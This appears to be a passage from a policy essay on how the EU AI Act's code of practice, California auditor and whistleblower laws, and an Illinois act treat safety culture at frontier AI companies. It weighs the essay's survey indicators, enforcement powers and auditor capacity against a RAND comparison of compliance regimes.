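The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks or biological weapons. The code of practice sets out one way to do this. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text on an unofficial website.

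In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of signs that a culture is healthy:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's framework to staff.
- People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
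- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
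- The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The measure concerns culture itself. Under the fifth indicator, an unused reporting channel does not count as a sign of health, which is sensible. The survey indicator covers how staff feel, which an organisation chart cannot show.

But the survey indicator has no minimum response rate or percentage, and companies don't have to publish the results. A company could cite a survey that only 30 per cent of its staff answered, as the FAA's safety office did in 2022. The indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could promote a healthy culture in other ways without running a survey.

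Measure 8.1 contains more that can be checked. A large signatory is presumed to meet it if, among other things, a board committee or other independent body oversees systemic risk, and at least one executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitors how the company manages it. This role closely matches that of an institutional lead whose job doesn't depend on the next release. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored named no executive in charge of risk.

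The code also requires companies to report more incidents than the Illinois act does. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, even if no one was hurt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act.

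### What a signature changes

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the culture measure. Meta and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index aren't on the list.

According to the code's own text, signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. It gives the company a recognised way to show compliance, and with it some legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny is a questionable reward, because a company could sign to attract less attention, as weak performers may have done with Responsible Care.

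Meta's Joel Kaplan objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). Euronews reported two weeks later that Meta still has to comply with the act. The company has to show in some other way that it manages systemic risk, but it never promised to promote a healthy risk culture or survey its staff.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and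 training data. The Mondaq article doesn't mention any questions about risk culture.

The AI Office can request whatever information it needs to judge whether a company complies. Signatories have agreed to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show the office how they follow the code. If a signatory relies on a staff survey as evidence of its safety culture, the office could reasonably ask for the questionnaire, the response rate and the results by department.

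The office also sees more than an Illinois official will. Signatories have to give it their reports on each powerful model without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In Illinois, the public gets the same redacted audit report as the state, so outsiders can question it.

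If a company's answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

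Information requests and model tests aren't good ways to find out whether staff are afraid. The AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes, may work better. Employees can use it without waiting for their employer to put them on an approved list. But only people willing to report a breach of the law will use it, and many failures of safety culture, such as laughing at someone who asks for another week of testing, aren't breaches.

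### California: a check on the auditor

California signed two bills on AI audits in 2026. Under AB 1405, the state will keep a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A spring 2026 draft of AB 1405, which may differ from the final version, banned conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct by auditors, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary.

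The register could help someone reading a safety-culture audit by showing whether the auditor is enrolled and, if the state publishes upheld complaints, whether there are any against it. It doesn't cover the developer's culture or documents. An upheld complaint could hurt an auditor more than one angry client could, which slightly weakens the incentive to please the client. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to be on California's register, but a company that chose one who wasn't might have to explain why.

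California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so this protection will probably matter more to their staff than the one in Illinois. Companies take a greater risk if they falsify a report, because someone who knows the truth can tell the state. The attorney general can then compare that person's account with the company's report.

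### What legal force adds

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, examined seven US regimes that make companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care follow security standards. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain. They then rated four ways of getting AI developers to protect their systems from theft and misuse:

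| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about schemes that don't exist yet, and they concern security, which is easier to write standards for than culture, but the reasoning behind them applies fairly well to culture too. A voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild or companies won't join, while a law can cover every company above a threshold. Four companies ignored the AI Safety Index's survey in 2026, and they would have faced greater consequences for ignoring a legal duty. Mitch and colleagues also list whistleblower reports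 as a way to verify compliance with government-enforced standards, but not in their outlines of the other two compliance regimes.

By their test, the weakest part of the Illinois act is its requirements, because each company writes its own. The EU's code has better requirements and the EU's regulator has stronger penalties, but the code doesn't require an outsider to check risk culture every year.

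Mitch and colleagues also caution that strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out. They think companies may follow a standard more sincerely if they helped write it. This matters for safety culture because people can obey a rule without believing in it.

A legal duty may also encourage box-ticking, which the IAEA's panel warned against in 1991. If a company's framework promises to answer every concern within 14 days, Illinois can fine the company for answering on day 15. A company that promises only "an appropriate process" has hardly promised anything it could break, so lawyers may advise companies to remove specific promises from their frameworks. Comparing the frameworks in force in 2028 with those of 2026 would show whether this has happened. If the numbers and deadlines have gone, the law has made the companies' promises harder to check.

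Finding qualified auditors could also be difficult, but perhaps only a few would be needed. An INPO team used to spend about 80 person-weeks on a plant. At that rate, annual audits of all twelve companies that had published frameworks by May 2025 would take 960 person-weeks, or about 20 people working 48 weeks each. The total could be lower because not all twelve will meet the Illinois thresholds, but an unfamiliar kind of audit may take longer than a nuclear one.

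Twenty people is not many, but it will be hard to find people who understand frontier models, know how to interview frightened employees, and have no ties to the companies. Illinois lets an accounting firm qualify by hiring or contracting AI safety experts, which fits the pairing that Homewood and colleagues favour. But many of those experts used to work for the developers or hope to. Every company already covered will also need its first audit in the same year.
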